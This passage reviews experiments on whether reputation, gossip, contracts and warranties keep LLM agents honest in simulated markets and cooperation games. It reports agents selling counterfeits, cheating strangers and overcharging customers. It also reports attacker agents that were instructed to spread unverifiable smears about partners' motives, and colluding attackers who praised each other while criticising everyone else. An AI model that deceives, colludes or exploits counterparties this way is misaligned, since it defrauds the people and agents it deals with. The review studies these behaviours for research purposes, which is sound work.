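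In a further test, the researchers posted bad news in a chat that the sellers shared. After news of higher fees, warranties reduced counterfeits from 7.4 per run under ratings alone to none. After news of an urgent debt, they reduced them from 9.6 to 1.0, but after news of a price war, only from 9.8 to 8.0. Oddly, ratings-only markets had far fewer counterfeits after bad news than in the main comparison, where there were 45.8. Sellers could also talk to each other in this test, so it does not isolate the effect of pressure.

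The mediator in Ng and Shen's market prevents cheating instead of penalising it. When both sides hand it a trade, it makes sure both deliver. It charged no fee, and agents used it for 58 per cent of trades. Honest agents' utility rose after each wave of attackers, from 359 in the first 50 rounds to 407 in the last.

The researchers refined the attackers' instructions over six versions, and the most damaging version lowered the total by 13 per cent, to 1350. Its attackers cited real trades and added claims about motives, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Honest agents could check the trades against the trading record, but not the motives. Between rounds 51 and 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5 per cent. A registry that lets agents comment on each other's intentions would be open to similar smears, even if it verified every transaction.

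Contracts gave the best results in the games but did worse than plain communication in the barter market. The extra steps in the market probably explain much of the difference. Players in the games voted on one contract and then played, while each contract in the barter market required a proposal, a signature and a delivery. Agents in the market completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only communicate, and they broke 21 per cent of the contracts that came due.

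In Erlei and Meub's study, every customer entered the market when liability rules forced experts to solve the customer's problem, even in one-off deals. Selfish experts still overcharged them.

All these guarantees work only if someone can tell whether the seller delivered. The simulations check this automatically, but, as with stakes, a forecast would be much harder to judge.

### Where reputation sustained cooperation

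Reputation had a much larger effect in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025). In their system, RepuNet, agents describe each partner's conduct in words and score it from −1 to 1. Agents can also pass on gossip and decide after each encounter whether to keep the partner. The researchers tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini in three settings, with five runs of each.

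| Share of cooperative behaviour in the last five rounds | Prisoner's dilemma | Saving energy | Investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reputation without gossip | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip without reputation | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Most of the benefit remained when agents could not gossip and judged partners only on their own experience. RepuNet is therefore better evidence for remembering partners and dropping bad ones than for shared ratings. That fits the results of Tewolde and colleagues, whose models cooperated more with a regular partner than with strangers whose history they could read. The gossip was also about 90 per cent positive, so it would be a poor way to warn agents about bad partners. Some agents cared about the group's welfare from the start, which gave cooperation a basis that a market of purely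 selfish agents would lack.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that word of mouth can work among selfish strangers. Its main game follows Nowak and Sigmund's model, in which agents can help strangers they will not meet again. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers tested eight language models, each told to maximise its own long-term payoff.

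In a game with no known end, six of the eight models never cooperated without gossip. GPT-4o mini cooperated 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent. With gossip, the rates ranged from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly did not cooperate even with gossip, as theory predicts, but some ordinary chat models still did.

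The system withstood some abuse. Agents gradually stopped helping a participant who always took and never gave. In another test, two attackers praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers. The honest agents compared what they heard with their own experience and discounted messages that contradicted it.

Written messages also worked better than bare scores. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told the agents which number meant good conduct. Even then, several models did worse than with messages. This may help explain the weaker results in *CoopEval*, where models had to interpret a list of past moves without anyone's judgement of those moves.

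However, the reported scores imply that each agent decided only four times whether to help, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether cooperation would last through thousands of deals. The gossip also reached every agent. *Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) found that the reach of gossip affects cooperation among agents that learn by trial and error, though those agents were not language models.

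### Why the results differ

The experiments differ most in what a bad record costs its owner and in what the agents are trying to achieve.

| Experiment | Agents' instructions | How others can respond to a bad record | Effect of the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Maximise own profit | Not buy, but they bought everything | Unknown, as every market had ratings |
| Erlei and Meub | Varied | Choose another expert | Helped by default, not with selfish instructions |
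| Ng and Shen | Maximise own utility | Refuse a trade | None visible |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximise own points | Cheat in return | Modest improvement |
| Ren and colleagues | Mixed | Drop the partner | Large improvement |
| Zhu and colleagues | Maximise own long-term payoff | Refuse to help | Large improvement, if the end is unknown |

Being able to avoid a cheat seems to matter a great deal. The most direct comparison comes from two versions of the barter market that had the same public score, only one of which let agents replace their neighbours. Honest agents earned 1352 when they could replace neighbours and 1105 when they couldn't. In the gossip game, agents could not choose whom they met, but they saved money by refusing to help, so punishing a cheat cost them nothing. The car-repair customers were free to leave but mostly didn't.

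Lasting names are not enough to make reputation work well. The players in *CoopEval* could not change names, yet their records had only a modest effect. These experiments also don't show how much damage identity resets would do to a working reputation system. Lei and colleagues' sellers could reset their identities, but they gained nothing from it because buyers ignored bad ratings. The barter market comes closest to testing this, because its attackers arrive under new names with perfect scores. It would be useful to start those newcomers at a low score next and measure whether honest agents lose less to them.

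The agents' instructions had the largest effect on honesty. Erlei and Meub told some experts to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer. In the anonymous markets without other safeguards, these experts gave the basic treatment to 2 per cent of customers with big problems, compared with 100 per cent for experts told to be selfish. Experts told to maximise the combined payoff of both sides were almost as honest, but charged so little that they lost money.

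An operator can therefore make its agent much more honest by adding one sentence to its instructions. But the customer cannot see that sentence, and a dishonest operator has no reason to write it. An agent's instructions are another hidden characteristic that the customer has to learn about from a record, an audit or a guarantee.

### Older models and newer ones

Most of these results come from old models. GPT-4o, which played every buyer and seller in TruthMarketTwin, dates from May 2024. The barter market used DeepSeek-V3, RepuNet used GPT-4o mini, and the gossip experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in *CoopEval*, and their developers have since replaced both.

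The age of the models probably affects the findings. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four one-off games, while the five newer models Tewolde and colleagues tested almost always cheated. Because bad ratings carried no penalty in TruthMarketTwin, its GPT-4o sellers may have been more honest than sellers run by a newer model would have been.

Models that reason well also seem to respond more closely to incentives. In the gossip game, they helped when a good reputation would benefit them later and refused when it wouldn't, while some chat models helped in both cases. If this continues, reputation could work better on newer agents wherever a bad record loses them business, but those agents would also be quicker to exploit a final round or a chance to reset their identity without penalty. Training against cheating could make them less likely to do so, since GPT-6.2 Astra cheated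 in fewer than 1% of Gray Swan's test runs, but those runs involved ordinary tasks, not deals with strangers.

Lei and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with buyers who cannot afford everything on offer. Sellers would then have to compete for customers, and a bad rating could lose them a sale.
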